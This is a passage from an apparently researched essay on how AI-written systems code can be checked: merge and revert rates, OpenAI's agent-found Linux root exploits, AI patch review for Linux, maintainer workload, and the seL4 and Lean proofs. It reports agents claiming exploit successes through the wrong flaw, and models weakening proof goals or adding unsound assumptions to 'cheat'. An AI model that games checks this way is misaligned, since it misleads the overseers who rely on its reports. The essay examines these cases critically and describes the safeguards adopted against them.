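He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow merged AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. They also call the merge rate essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%, which means the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%.

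These measurements are weak evidence about whether the code is correct. If a bot's review or a silent approval is enough to get a change through, the merge rate partly measures how lenient the approval process is. People revert a change only after they notice a problem, so a hidden security flaw doesn't affect the revert rate. Bug fixes also grew faster than other changes, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old code or new. The earlier, fuller reviews may also have caught few defects, in which case cutting them back would hardly affect the number of reverts. The researchers accept that they can't rule out a decline in quality.

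The company sells online customer-support software, so it can probably fix many mistakes with a quick update. But a kernel's users may not install an update for months, and an attacker can exploit the flaw in the meantime.

Public projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces. Weighting by contributor removes the gap, so a few prolific people may account for it. For contributors classed as "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents, the rate fell below 30%. But the same group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before any traces of AI appear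 in the study's data, so AI can't explain the whole difference.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code they were changing got these pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

### Human-written kernels are unverified too

A defender of AI-written kernels could reply that nobody has proved Linux correct either, yet people rely on it. Linux is a good test of what review and use can achieve, because developers have reviewed its code for decades and it runs on billions of devices.

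In mid-October 2026, OpenAI used an unreleased model to search the latest version of Linux for flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) gives the results of each stage. An exploit here is a program that uses such a flaw to take control.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the agents reported | 2,308 |
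| Flaws that other agents reproduced in isolated virtual machines | 1,724 |
| Working exploits that gave full control | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 |

The first stage took 12 hours and the second took 30. The run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws. OpenAI had first narrowed the search to the parts of the kernel that matter for security and that ordinary users can reach, about 7% of the code. ENTER.CO's *OpenAI: su IA encontró 948 exploits de privilegios en Linux* puts that portion at 2.8 million lines, which works out to about one confirmed flaw per 3,000 lines.

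OpenAI has a commercial interest in these results. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* complains that the report reads like marketing for the unnamed model. But outsiders can check a reported flaw, and when OpenAI finished its analysis after 10 days, the people who maintain Linux had already patched 61 of the 948 in the main version. Another 43 had patches in preparation, and people were publicly reporting and discussing 299 more. TechRadar infers that some of the flaws weren't new, so although the agents confirmed 948, they may have been the first to find far fewer.

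Other searches support the general result. InfoQ (2026) reports five confirmed kernel vulnerabilities that Carlini found with Claude, and quotes a reader's comment about flaws that human auditors had missed for 23 years.

The objection is right that review and use don't prove a kernel is secure. Linux still had hundreds of serious flaws after decades of both, so that history is not evidence that an attacker can't break in.

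Ordinary use still exposes some bugs. Suppose a bug corrupts a file once in every billion writes. A billion devices that each write one file a day would trigger it about once a day, and someone would eventually trace the cause. But a bug that appears only after a sequence of requests no ordinary program would make can survive any amount of such use, and an attacker can look for that sequence.

Linux's record is therefore much better evidence of how it performs in ordinary use than of how well it withstands a capable attacker. Linux also has people who fix reported flaws, which a newly generated kernel may not.

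The fairest comparison would be to run the same search on an AI-written kernel. OpenAI's run cost about 43 cents per line audited, including work on exploits and patches. At that rate, searching the 38-minute kernel would cost about $2,200, roughly 100 times what its output tokens cost, and searching Ginux would cost about $60,000. These estimates are very rough, partly because the 38-minute kernel had no ordinary users for an attacker to start from. They suggest that a serious search of a small kernel is affordable, though far more expensive than writing the kernel.

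### Twenty successes that used the wrong flaw

In an early run, OpenAI's agents claimed 200 successful exploits. Human reviewers found that 20 of them had taken control of the machine through a previously unknown flaw instead of the one the agent was supposed to be testing.

These 20 exploits worked, so a test that checked only whether the agent gained control would have passed them all. But they didn't show that the assigned flaws were exploitable. Someone who trusted the results could have patched the assigned flaw, recorded the problem as solved and left in place the flaw the agent had used. OpenAI tightened the instructions and added an independent check that each exploit uses the assigned flaw.

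The agents failed to reproduce 584 of the 2,308 possible flaws, but that doesn't show that those flaws don't exist. TechRadar reports that only about 3% of the remaining findings came from mistaken analysis, though it's unclear which findings it means. If it means 3% of the 584, we still don't know whether most of the 584 are real flaws.

OpenAI describes discovery as the easier part of the work. Its researchers had more findings than they could examine by hand, and had difficulty deciding which were real, what harm they could do and which to report first. Human researchers still review every exploit, patch and severity rating before anything goes to the Linux developers.

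### Why more bug-finding doesn't show that no bugs remain

According to ENTER.CO, an OpenAI run in July with GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 exploits of this kind for $513,690. Three months later, the newer model produced more than five times as many for about two and a half times the money. Some of the 948 flaws may have entered Linux between the two runs, but most probably did not. Fixing all 166 flaws in July would therefore probably have left hundreds of other exploitable flaws in the kernel.

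The October run doesn't settle the matter either. It covered 7% of the code and searched mainly for flaws that give an attacker control or leak information, so it would have missed a bug that makes a file system occasionally store the wrong data. A later model might also find more flaws in the same 7%. A future search that found nothing would be encouraging, but it would show only that the model used found none of the faults it was looking for, in the code it examined, within its budget.

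Two separate searches can give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain undiscovered. Suppose one finds 100 flaws and the other finds 80, with 40 in common. The second search found 40% of the flaws the first one found. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, there are 80 / 0.4 = 200 in total. Together the searches found 140 different flaws, so about 60 remain.

The estimate assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the searches are independent. Real searches tend to find the same easy flaws, which raises the overlap and makes the estimate too low. A flaw that neither method can detect doesn't affect the calculation. The overlap may be especially large with two AI models, given the shared mistakes that Ron and colleagues found.

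### AI reviewers for Linux patches

AI can also review changes before they enter the Linux kernel. Developers email their proposed changes, called patches, to public mailing lists. Maintainers, each responsible for part of the kernel, decide which patches to accept.

*Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, 2026) announced an AI system that reviews every patch sent to the main Linux mailing list and several others. Google, Gushchin's employer, pays for the computing. Sashiko used Gemini 3.1 Pro when it launched in March. It reviews each patch in several stages so that the model examines it from different angles.

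To test Sashiko, Gushchin took 1,000 recent bugs that developers had later traced to particular patches. It found 53% of them, up from a little over 30% a couple of months earlier. Human reviewers had missed all 1,000, so the project's own documentation describes Sashiko as already above the human level "in some sense".

That comparison favours Sashiko because Gushchin chose 1,000 bugs that were fixed after the patch had gone in. Human reviewers had missed every one, so people would score zero on this set however good they were. The test shows that AI review finds many bugs that people miss, which is a strong reason to use both, but it doesn't measure how many of the bugs that people catch Sashiko would also catch. The set also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet.

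False alarms are harder to measure. According to the documentation, limited manual checks put them "well within 20% range", mostly in a grey area. How many false alarms that implies depends on what the 20% is a share of. Suppose that 10% of the 18,533 changes in a recent Linux release contained a bug and that Sashiko found 53% of those bugs, or 982.

| If 20% means | False alarms | Share of all warnings that are false |
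|---|---|---|
| 20% of the warnings are wrong | 246 | 20% |
| 20% of the bug-free patches get a warning | 3,336 | 77% |

Sashiko misses 871 bugs under either meaning. The first is more likely, because the figure came from checking the system's reviews by hand. To measure the second, developers would need a collection of patches known to be free of bugs. Gushchin asks for one, but someone would first have to verify that those patches are correct.

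Maintainers had mixed reactions. In *Re: Introduce Sashiko*, a memory management developer called the planned email reviews premature for that part of the kernel and wanted fewer false alarms first, but was already using the web version. Sashiko's output varies between runs on the same patch, so running it again may reveal another bug but also produces more comments for someone to check.

By August, the developers had secured a budget to use Meta's language models as well. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) says they run several leading models on each patch to weed out invented problems. Keeping only the problems that several models report would reduce false alarms, but it would also discard any real bug that only one model flagged.

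### The load on maintainers

A bug report saves maintainers work only if it is easier to check than the bug was to find. Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer, said in March that the private security list had gone from two or three reports a week to five to ten a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. At that rate, 948 reports would arrive in three to six months.

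Most of the reports were sound, according to Tarreau, but many described the same bugs, because different people had run similar AI tools on the same code. Nobody outside the private list could see what others had already reported. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable". The project now treats flaws found with AI as public knowledge and asks people to report them directly to the relevant maintainers.

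The number of security flaws fixed in each Linux release has also risen sharply. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reports that the number was about 500 for much of the 6.x series, passed 1,500 with Linux 7.2 and could exceed 2,000 with 7.3. This is mainly because people are using AI to look harder for flaws, so the rise doesn't mean Linux is getting worse. Many of the bug reports concern obscure drivers, and some describe problems that don't exist.

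Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the networking code, wrote, "We are completely overwhelmed." He estimated that AI had prompted between a third and a half of the 648 patches in one batch, and that these were low-priority fixes, clean-ups or clarifications. People would have to consider those roughly 200 to 300 patches even if all of them were correct.

Some maintainers have responded by limiting what they accept. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases, barred AI-generated patches from the kernel's staging area, except for genuine security fixes. Others are removing code. One developer proposed deleting nearly 28,000 lines of networking drivers for old hardware, because AI tools and fuzzers kept finding faults that maintainers had to investigate even if nobody used the hardware. Deleting unused code is an easy way to narrow the verification gap, since nobody then has to check it.

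### Who answers for AI-assisted code

Linux accepts AI-assisted contributions, but a person has to submit them. As of early November 2026, *AI Coding Assistants*, in the Linux kernel documentation, requires the submitter to review all AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the kernel's licence and take full responsibility for it. The submitter must also add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to contribute the code. An AI agent may not add this line, because only a human can legally certify this.

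The rules for finding bugs with AI respond to the maintainers' workload. For anything beyond a trivial bug, the assistant must try to reproduce the fault before anyone reports it. It must then write a fix, check that the fix works and state what it couldn't build or test. It must leave the result for a person to review and "must never send anything itself".

Until recently, Linux kernel contributors also had to disclose their use of AI, and in September the documentation still asked for an "Assisted-by: LLM" line on AI-assisted patches. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* reports that only 1,884 of the 18,533 changes (about 10%) made during the development of Linux 7.3 had the line, while one maintainer guessed that about 90% of contributors used AI. Some people didn't know about the rule and others ignored it, so a patch without the line could still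 be AI-written. Senior maintainers agreed on 8 October to drop the requirement, and by early November it was gone from the documentation.

Torvalds supported the change. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*, he thinks developers should understand their code, whatever tools they use. That is a sensible standard, but maintainers can't easily tell whether a submitter meets it, because the sign-off line is the same whether the person read the patch closely or barely looked at it. The rule also works best for patches small enough to read. A contributor would need about 700 hours to read a component as large as Ginux once, at 200 lines an hour.

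## What does it take people to prove a kernel correct?

A proof checker can confirm a proof only after someone has written it. The best-documented case is seL4, a microkernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the kernel's developers finished the main proof on 29 July 2009. The proof was more than twenty times as long as the code and took about five times as much work as the kernel, not counting the tools the team had to build.

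### Proving a page allocator correct

A page allocator, the part of a kernel that hands out memory in fixed-size blocks called frames, is small enough to show how such a proof works. Its specification needs only two pieces of data. The set `free` contains the unused frames, and `owner` records which program holds each of the others.

When a program p asks for memory, the operation `alloc` returns a frame f. Three statements specify it:

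- Precondition: at least one frame is free.
- Postcondition: f was free before the call, is free no longer and now belongs to p. Nothing else has changed.
- Invariant: a frame is free exactly when it has no owner. This has to be true before and after every operation.

Logicians write this as a Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}, which means that if P is true and the code C runs, Q is true afterwards. If A and O are the values of `free` and `owner` before the call, the triple is

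{free = A, owner = O, A is not empty, invariant}

f := alloc(p)

{f ∈ A, free = A ∖ {f}, owner = O with f now assigned to p, invariant}

Real code can't store a mathematical set, so suppose it keeps the free frames in the first n entries of an array called `stack`:

```
alloc(p):
    n = n - 1
    f = stack[n]
    owner[f] = p
    return f
```

The array represents the set if free = {stack[0], …, stack[n−1]}. The main thing to prove is that dropping the last entry from the array removes f from the set. With n as the count before the call, that means

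{stack[0], …, stack[n−2]} = A ∖ {f}

This is false if f is in the array twice, because f would still be listed as free after the call. The proof can't continue until someone adds another invariant, that no frame appears in the array twice. `alloc` preserves it, since removing an entry can't create a duplicate.

The code that takes frames back has to preserve this property too. Suppose that code adds whatever frame the program names to the end of the array. A program could release frame 7 twice, and the array would then contain it twice, so the proof fails at the line that adds the frame. The programmer can fix this by checking that the program owns the frame before accepting it. A frame with an owner isn't free, so it can't already be in the array.

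A typical test would allocate every frame, check that they are all different, release them and start again. The faulty code would pass however often the test ran, because the test never releases the same frame twice. After a double release, two programs could both receive frame 7 and read each other's data. A tester could add a double release to the test, but the proof covers sequences of operations of any length. If the invariants hold when the kernel starts and every operation preserves them, they always hold.

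### From the specification to the C code

Klein and colleagues used the same method for a whole kernel, seL4, in the proof assistant Isabelle. They described the kernel at three levels of detail, which differ, for example, in how they describe the scheduler.

| Level | How the kernel chooses the next thread | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | Pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread | 4,900 lines |
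| Executable specification | Search the queues from the highest priority to the lowest and take the first thread that can run | 13,000 lines, generated from 5,700 lines of Haskell |
| C code | Do the same search with pointers, arrays and packed bits | 8,700 lines |

The abstract specification describes what the kernel does, and the executable specification also describes how the kernel does it. The team wrote its early prototype in Haskell, which is close enough to mathematics for a tool to translate it into Isabelle.

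They then proved that each level refines the one above it, meaning that everything the more detailed version can do is something the less detailed one allows. The proof starts from a relation R that matches detailed states with abstract ones, like the equation between the array and the set of free frames. For every operation, it has to show the following:

1. Take any detailed state s and abstract state σ that R matches.
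2. Suppose the detailed version can go from s to s′.
3. Then the abstract version can go from σ to some state σ′ that R matches with s′.

The C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract one, so the C code refines the abstract specification too. The proof holds even if user programs change any memory they can access in any way, so it covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. It also shows that every system call finishes and that the kernel never follows a null pointer.

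The abstract specification places few constraints on the scheduler, though. In the 2009 version, a kernel that always chose the idle thread would have met the requirement in the first row of the table.

Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants, which took about 80% of the effort in the step from the abstract to the executable specification. Some are simple, such as the rule that two objects in the kernel's memory never overlap. Proving an invariant takes a lot of work because every operation in the kernel has to preserve it, including operations that seem unrelated to it.

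The hardest invariants concern reusing memory. Before seL4 turns a block of memory into something new, no part of the kernel may still refer to the old contents. Searching all of memory for leftover references would be slow, so seL4 keeps a tree of capabilities, which are tokens that give a program specific rights to an object. In some cases it checks only whether the block's capability has children in the tree, which takes a single pointer comparison. To show that this check is enough, the team had to prove a chain of facts about the whole kernel, including that any object still in use has a capability somewhere and that this capability would be a child of the block's.

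### The bugs the proof found

During the first refinement proof, the team made about 500 changes to the two specifications, and about half of them fixed mistakes in the algorithms or the design. The team therefore removed these deeper errors before it started proving anything about the C code.

The C code still had many simpler defects. Students using the kernel in several projects and developers adapting it to x86 processors had already found 16. The proof exposed another 144, about one for every 50 lines it covered. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or places that a programmer had forgotten to update. For example, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but in one place the code checked for zero.

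Student projects aren't systematic testing, so a determined tester would probably have found more than 16 of the 160 known defects. But Klein and colleagues also found a surprising number of typing errors in the executable specification, which they describe as relatively well tested. Many of the mistakes could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole.

### How much work it took

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, break down the effort:

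| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing the kernel and writing it in Haskell | 2 |
| Writing the C code | 0.2 |
| Building reusable proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Writing the specifications in Isabelle | 0.5 |
| Proving that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
| Proving that the C code refines the executable specification | 3 |
| Total | 22.7 |

The main proof of seL4 and its tools took about 20 person-years, which the team worked over a little more than four calendar years, from April 2005 to July 2009. A claim that seL4 took "twenty years" is therefore right only in person-years. Verification of new features and processors has continued since then, and about twenty calendar years have now passed since the project began.

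The two refinement proofs contain about 165,000 lines, or 19 for each line of C in the kernel, and the libraries bring the total to 200,000. The proof leaves out the boot code, so Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, counts 7,500 lines of C as covered. With 11 person-years spent on the proof, that is about 57 lines of C per person per month.

Proving a later addition correct took almost exactly the same effort per line. The addition was a "fastpath", 287 lines of heavily optimised C that handle the most common kind of message between programs. One experienced engineer spent about five months on the proof, which is again 57 lines of code a month, and the proof was about 21 times as long as the code.

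At that rate, one person would need about seven and a half years to prove a kernel of 5,100 lines, the size of the one Fable 5 wrote in 38 minutes. The real figure could be lower, because Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel like seL4 to need only 6 person-years of proof, or higher, because Fable 5 didn't design its kernel to make it easy to prove correct. Larger kernels would take even longer. Heiser (2026) writes in *seL4: Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics* that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so doubling the specification roughly quadruples the work.

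By the standards of software that has to be highly reliable, seL4 was cheap. In 2014, Klein and colleagues put the cost of the kernel and proof at $362 per line of code, and the cost of repeating the work for a new kernel at $127. An industry rule of thumb for software certified to the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard, was $1,000 per line, and that level doesn't require a proof about the code. (The 2009 paper gave this figure as $10,000, which the later paper corrects as a typo.)

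The main proof also reduced the work needed for later ones. To show that seL4 enforces integrity, meaning that a program can't change data without permission, the team only had to reason about the abstract specification, because refinement ensures that the result also holds for the C code. That took 7.4 person-months, about a tenth of what they estimate a direct proof about the C code would have taken. Confidentiality, meaning that a program can't learn anything without permission, took 40.7 person-months, partly because they had to remove open choices, such as the scheduler's, from the abstract specification. According to Heiser, the proofs now total more than a million lines.

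### What the theorem assumes

The 2009 proof covered seL4's C code but assumed that the compiler was correct. To remove that assumption, the team first tried CompCert, a C compiler with its own correctness proof, but the verified kernel crashed when compiled with it. The fault was in seL4's instructions to the linker, which relied on behaviour of GCC that the C standard doesn't guarantee.

The developers then compared the C code with the machine code GCC produced from it. For each function, their tools translate both into the same logical form, and automatic solvers try to prove that the two match. This work took about two person-years. By 2014, when GCC used only its basic optimisations, the method worked for every function in the original proof except those that control the hardware directly. With the stronger optimisations that the kernel normally uses, it worked for 214 of 266 functions.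 Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists compiled code as verified on ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V processors.

On those processors, users no longer have to trust the compiler, though they do have to trust the tools that check its output. Four other assumptions remain:

- The hardware works as its manual describes.
- The hand-written assembly is correct, including the code that saves and restores registers when the kernel switches threads.
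- The kernel correctly manages the processor's caches and its stored copies of address translations.
- The boot code leaves the kernel in a state where all the invariants hold.

These assumptions can fail. In July 2026, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) announced a fix for a bug that let a program crash the whole system on 32-bit Arm processors. The kernel didn't check whether a frame was still mapped before performing cache maintenance on it. The bug affected every earlier version, including verified ones, because the proof assumed that cache maintenance was correct. To trigger it, a program needed the right to map and unmap page tables, which many systems built on seL4 don't give to their components. Another bug let one thread overwrite a register belonging to another. It also affected verified versions, because the proof doesn't cover switching between threads.

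The next release, 17.0.0, fixed more problems in unverified versions and in code outside the proofs. The seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting some of them. None of these announcements mentions a violation of the theorem, which suggests that the proof has held where it applies and that attackers and auditors are more likely to find bugs in the code it doesn't cover.

### Which versions are verified

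Each seL4 proof applies to one configuration, meaning a particular processor type and set of options. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with its more recent announcements and the Trustworthy Systems page. A dash means none of these sources reports a completed proof.

| Configuration | C code meets its specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Compiled code |
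|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (ARMv7) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, running virtual machines | Yes | – | – |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, since 2026 | – |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes, except the fastpath | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V with limits on processor time | Yes, since 2026 | – | – |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes, except the fastpath | – | – |

The option to limit each thread's processor time matters for cars and aircraft, where a less important program mustn't delay a critical one. The proof of this option on RISC-V exposed faults, some of which version 16.0.0 fixed. None of the configurations covers the hardware that controls which memory a device can access. If software sets up that hardware wrongly, a disk or network card could overwrite memory that the proof assumes is safe.

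All of these proofs are for a kernel running on a single processor core. Lewis (2024), in *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification*, calls seL4 the world's most highly assured kernel but adds in a footnote, "only when running on a single core". Heiser wrote in March 2026 that this was still the case. seL4 can run on several cores, but without the guarantee. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) fixed a null-pointer crash in one multicore version, a kind of fault that the proof rules out on one core.

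People are working on a proof for a multikernel, which runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core. If the copies share almost no data, each behaves much like a single-core kernel, so people can reuse much of the existing proof.

### Designing a kernel around its proof

seL4's developers kept concurrency out of the kernel as far as they could. It runs with interrupts mostly off and checks for waiting ones only at a few chosen points, so other code can't interfere halfway through an operation. Device drivers run in user mode. The programmers also avoided parts of C that complicate proofs, such as calling a function through a pointer. These restrictions cost little speed. On the processor the team used in 2009, sending a message took 224 cycles, compared with 206 for hand-written assembly code in a similar kernel.

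Researchers at the University of Washington published Hyperkernel in 2017, having restricted its design much further so that software could do the proofs. They used an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy a logical formula or shows that there are none. In the lecture slides *Verification and seL4*, Heiser (2021) lists Hyperkernel as an automatic proof of functional correctness for a simple system, and describes proofs written by people as very labour-intensive.

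Loops that can run any number of times are hard to handle with a solver, so Hyperkernel removes them from its system calls. On Unix, for example, a program that asks for a second handle to an open file gets the lowest unused number, which the kernel has to search for. In Hyperkernel, the program picks the number itself and the kernel only checks that it is unused. The program also picks the memory frame it wants, and the kernel checks that the frame is free. Replacing the search with a check gives the solver a much simpler formula.

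The designers verified 50 system calls and other entry points this way, and the solver needed only minutes. They still had to write the specification and invariants by hand, but not a proof hundreds of thousands of lines long. In return, they gave up the usual Unix interface and left the searching to code in user mode. Like seL4's proof, theirs covered a single core and left out the start-up code.

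Yale University's CertiKOS was built for multicore machines. A version published in 2016 has about 6,500 lines of C and assembly and runs on ordinary x86 hardware. It uses many separate locks, so several cores can run kernel code at the same time as long as they don't need the same data.

Its developers limited the number of interleavings they had to consider by dividing the kernel into many thin layers, each with its own specification. At the bottom, they proved that a lock lets only one core at a time use the data it protects. In the layers above, they could then treat everything a thread does while holding the lock as one step, because no other core can see or change the data in between. They wrote the proofs by hand in the proof assistant Coq, and reported that adding concurrency took less than two person-years.

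That figure isn't directly comparable with seL4's 11, because the Yale team started from a single-core kernel they had already verified and tools they had already built. They also assumed that all cores see writes to memory in the same order. Real x86 processors can delay a core's writes, so another core may briefly read an old value. The proof doesn't cover code whose correctness depends on those delays.

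## How much of the proving can AI do?

AI models can now write most of the proofs for some kinds of systems code, if people have already stated exactly what to prove. The best results are for cryptographic code, where published standards define what each routine must compute. The two refinement proofs for seL4 took 11 person-years. An automatic prover tested on theorems from seL4 succeeded mainly on those with short proofs.

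### Proposing and checking

Most AI provers work in a loop:

1. The proof assistant displays the current goal, which is the statement that still needs a proof.
2. The model proposes a step. This is usually a tactic, a command that splits or simplifies the goal, together with the names of earlier theorems to use.
3. The proof assistant tries the step. If the step is valid, the goal changes or disappears. Otherwise the proof assistant returns an error.
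4. The model uses the new goal or the error to choose its next step, and continues until no goals remain.

Some systems have the model write a whole proof at once and then repair it, but the proof assistant still checks every step.

One seL4 theorem states that if the kernel's memory has no dangling pointers, swapping two capabilities (the tokens that give programs their rights) won't create any. The human proof has three steps. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, gave the theorem to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Both models misused the main tactic and cited theorems that don't exist. Isabelle rejected their proofs, and feeding the error messages back to the models for several rounds didn't help.

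These failures wasted some computing time but did no other harm. A proof checker tests every step against fixed logical rules, so a proof that relies on an invented theorem fails. Generated code is riskier because a mistake can pass the tests and reach users. If the theorem states the intended property and the proof checker works, nobody has to trust the model or even read its proof. But the model must not be able to change the theorem, or it could prove an easier one instead.

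A failed proof can also reveal a bug. *MAESTRO* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which models had to write a network-flow algorithm and prove that it met a given specification. Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 both wrote the standard algorithm, which passed every test that a second agent devised. Then the proof got stuck, and an agent traced the problem to a graph that listed the same connection twice, a case the specification treats differently from the textbooks. Opus 5 corrected the code and completed the proof.

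A proof can fail even when the code is correct, because the model chose a poor strategy or missed a helper theorem. In Li and colleagues' system, agents that get stuck explain why, and a coordinating agent decides whether to try again, change the plan or look for a counterexample. Lean must also check any agent's claim that a theorem is false.

### Theorems from seL4

The team that tried the capability theorem on GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro also built its own prover for seL4. The researchers trained a small language model on 26,081 theorems from a collection of 29,125 in the existing seL4 proofs, and tested it on about 2,800 others.

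At each stage of the search, the model proposes 128 possible next steps for each of up to five promising goals. Other software then narrows down the possibilities:

- When Isabelle rejects a step, a repair program tries the same theorems with common tactics, or replaces an invented theorem name with similar real ones.
- Two testing tools look for counterexamples to each new goal, and the prover drops any goal that is false or a duplicate.
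- If the search runs out of attempts, Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that passes goals to automatic solvers, tries to finish the 16 most promising ones.

For one theorem about adding signed numbers, the model proposed 8,445 steps. About 44% of them led to duplicate goals, and counterexamples eliminated 52% of the rest, which left about 2,250.

| Method | Share of theorems proved |
|---|---|
| The full system | 77.6% |
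| Sledgehammer alone | 40.3% |
| FVEL, a fine-tuned model that writes whole proofs | 7.8% |
| Isabelle's standard automatic tactics | 5.9% |
| Selene, which asks GPT-4o for whole proofs | 5.6% |

The system proved nearly twice as many theorems as Sledgehammer, which uses no language model. But the theorems it proved account for only 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs. The human proofs of these theorems average about three lines, while the human proofs of the theorems it failed to prove average well over ten. The system proved only about 20% of the 393 theorems with human proofs longer than ten lines.

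The logs show two main problems. The first is invalid steps. The system tried 7.8 million steps on 241 of the theorems it failed to prove, and Isabelle rejected 70% of those steps. About 60% of the errors came from citing theorems that weren't available. The second problem is planning. Fewer than 4% of the failed searches the team examined for depth got stuck within ten steps. The rest got further and then used up their budget.

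He and colleagues also estimate that the system saves 71.1% of human effort, based on a simulation in which it finishes proofs that people have started. This is hard to reconcile with their main result, that the system proved 77.6% of the theorems without any help, because each of those proofs saves all the effort. The share of proof lines is a better guide to the work saved, since an average over theorems counts a one-line proof as much as a hundred-line one.

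Because the seL4 proofs are public, the model may have seen some of the answers before the team trained it. Many of the test theorems are also closely related to theorems in the training set. But the system proved 69.8% of a harder set, drawn from three parts of the project that the team had left out of its own training data. Its longer proofs also had little in common with the human ones, so it probably wasn't just repeating them.

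A more important limitation is that people had already chosen every theorem, including the invariants and helper theorems. A team verifying a new kernel would have to find its own invariants before a prover like this could start proving them. Invariants accounted for most of the work in seL4's first refinement proof.

### Cryptographic code for Windows

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger project, in which agents wrote the proofs for newly verified code. Most of the team works or has worked at Microsoft. Their September draft covers 16,680 lines of Rust, some of which are part of SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows. That part includes the hash function SHA-3 and ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on secret keys that should resist quantum computers. The rest is experimental code that extends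 SymCrypt.

A tool called Aeneas translates each Rust function into a mathematical function in Lean that gives the same result. Rust's ownership rules usually allow the Lean version to leave out pointers and memory.

For example, ML-KEM often needs the remainder when it divides a number x by 3,329. It can avoid a slow division by multiplying x by 1,290,168, dropping the last 32 binary digits, and subtracting 3,329 times the result from x. For x = 5,000, the result is 1, so the remainder is 5,000 − 3,329 = 1,671. The Lean theorem states that the method gives the right remainder for every x below 6,658 and that the arithmetic never overflows. Lean's automatic tactics prove it in two lines.

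Agents produced about 5,100 theorems with 125,000 lines of proof, or about 7.5 lines for each line of Rust, though harder functions need much longer proofs. Ho and colleagues estimate that verifying the code from scratch costs an average of "a few dollars per line of Rust", though the cost varies widely. At that rate, verifying all 16,680 lines again would cost tens of thousands of dollars. The estimate appears to cover the use of the models but not people's time, so it isn't directly comparable with the $127 per line that the seL4 team expected a second kernel to cost.

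The work has also become much faster. The team initially needed about six months to verify one part of ML-KEM, but by September an agent could formalise, implement and verify another algorithm in about a week, with a few days of human review. The tools and the models both improved during the project, and the team doesn't try to measure how much each contributed to the speedup.

Ho and colleagues timed models on seven hard proofs, each of which the team thought would take a person hours and hundreds of lines. Claude Opus 5 was the only model to finish each of the seven in a single session. On average, it was about 2.8 times as fast as Opus 4.8 and cost 40% as much. These averages include only successful runs, so they may overstate the performance of models that failed on the hardest proofs. The sample is also small, with only seven proofs from one project.

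In one case, an agent wrote a 1,400-line proof in less than an hour. ML-KEM fills an array with pseudo-random numbers and rejects any that are 3,329 or larger, so in principle it might keep rejecting numbers forever. The proof shows that it can't:

1. The function that generates the numbers shuffles a fixed set of possible states without ever sending two states to the same place.
2. Repeating it must therefore eventually bring back the initial state.
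3. That state contains runs of zeros, which the algorithm accepts as valid numbers.
4. After enough repetitions, the array must be full.

Two researchers, Barbosa and Schwabe, had already published the argument. The agent turned it into a formal proof, which can take a person a long time.

The proofs also exposed bugs. In the code for FrodoKEM, another key-exchange method, a function should return 255 if two arrays are equal and 0 if they differ. It shifted a number by 8 bits instead of 16, so for some unequal arrays it returned something other than 0. This could have made the output depend on a secret when it shouldn't. A test with arrays that differed only slightly would have missed the mistake, because the function still returned 0 for them.

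People decided what each algorithm had to do. Agents helped translate the standards into Lean, and experts designed and reviewed the result. The core specifications and trusted descriptions of processor instructions total 2,827 lines, far fewer than the proofs. During proof work, agents needed a person's approval to change the specifications, assumptions or Rust code. Ho and colleagues report that these restrictions were necessary because models still tried to "cheat" by weakening a goal or adding an unsound assumption.

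The team has published the ML-KEM and SHA-3 proofs, so outsiders can check them. Multiplying the cost per line by the 5,100 lines of the 38-minute kernel wouldn't give a reliable estimate, because Aeneas doesn't support concurrency or raw pointers and supports unsafe Rust only in part. People would have to describe those parts of a kernel by hand.

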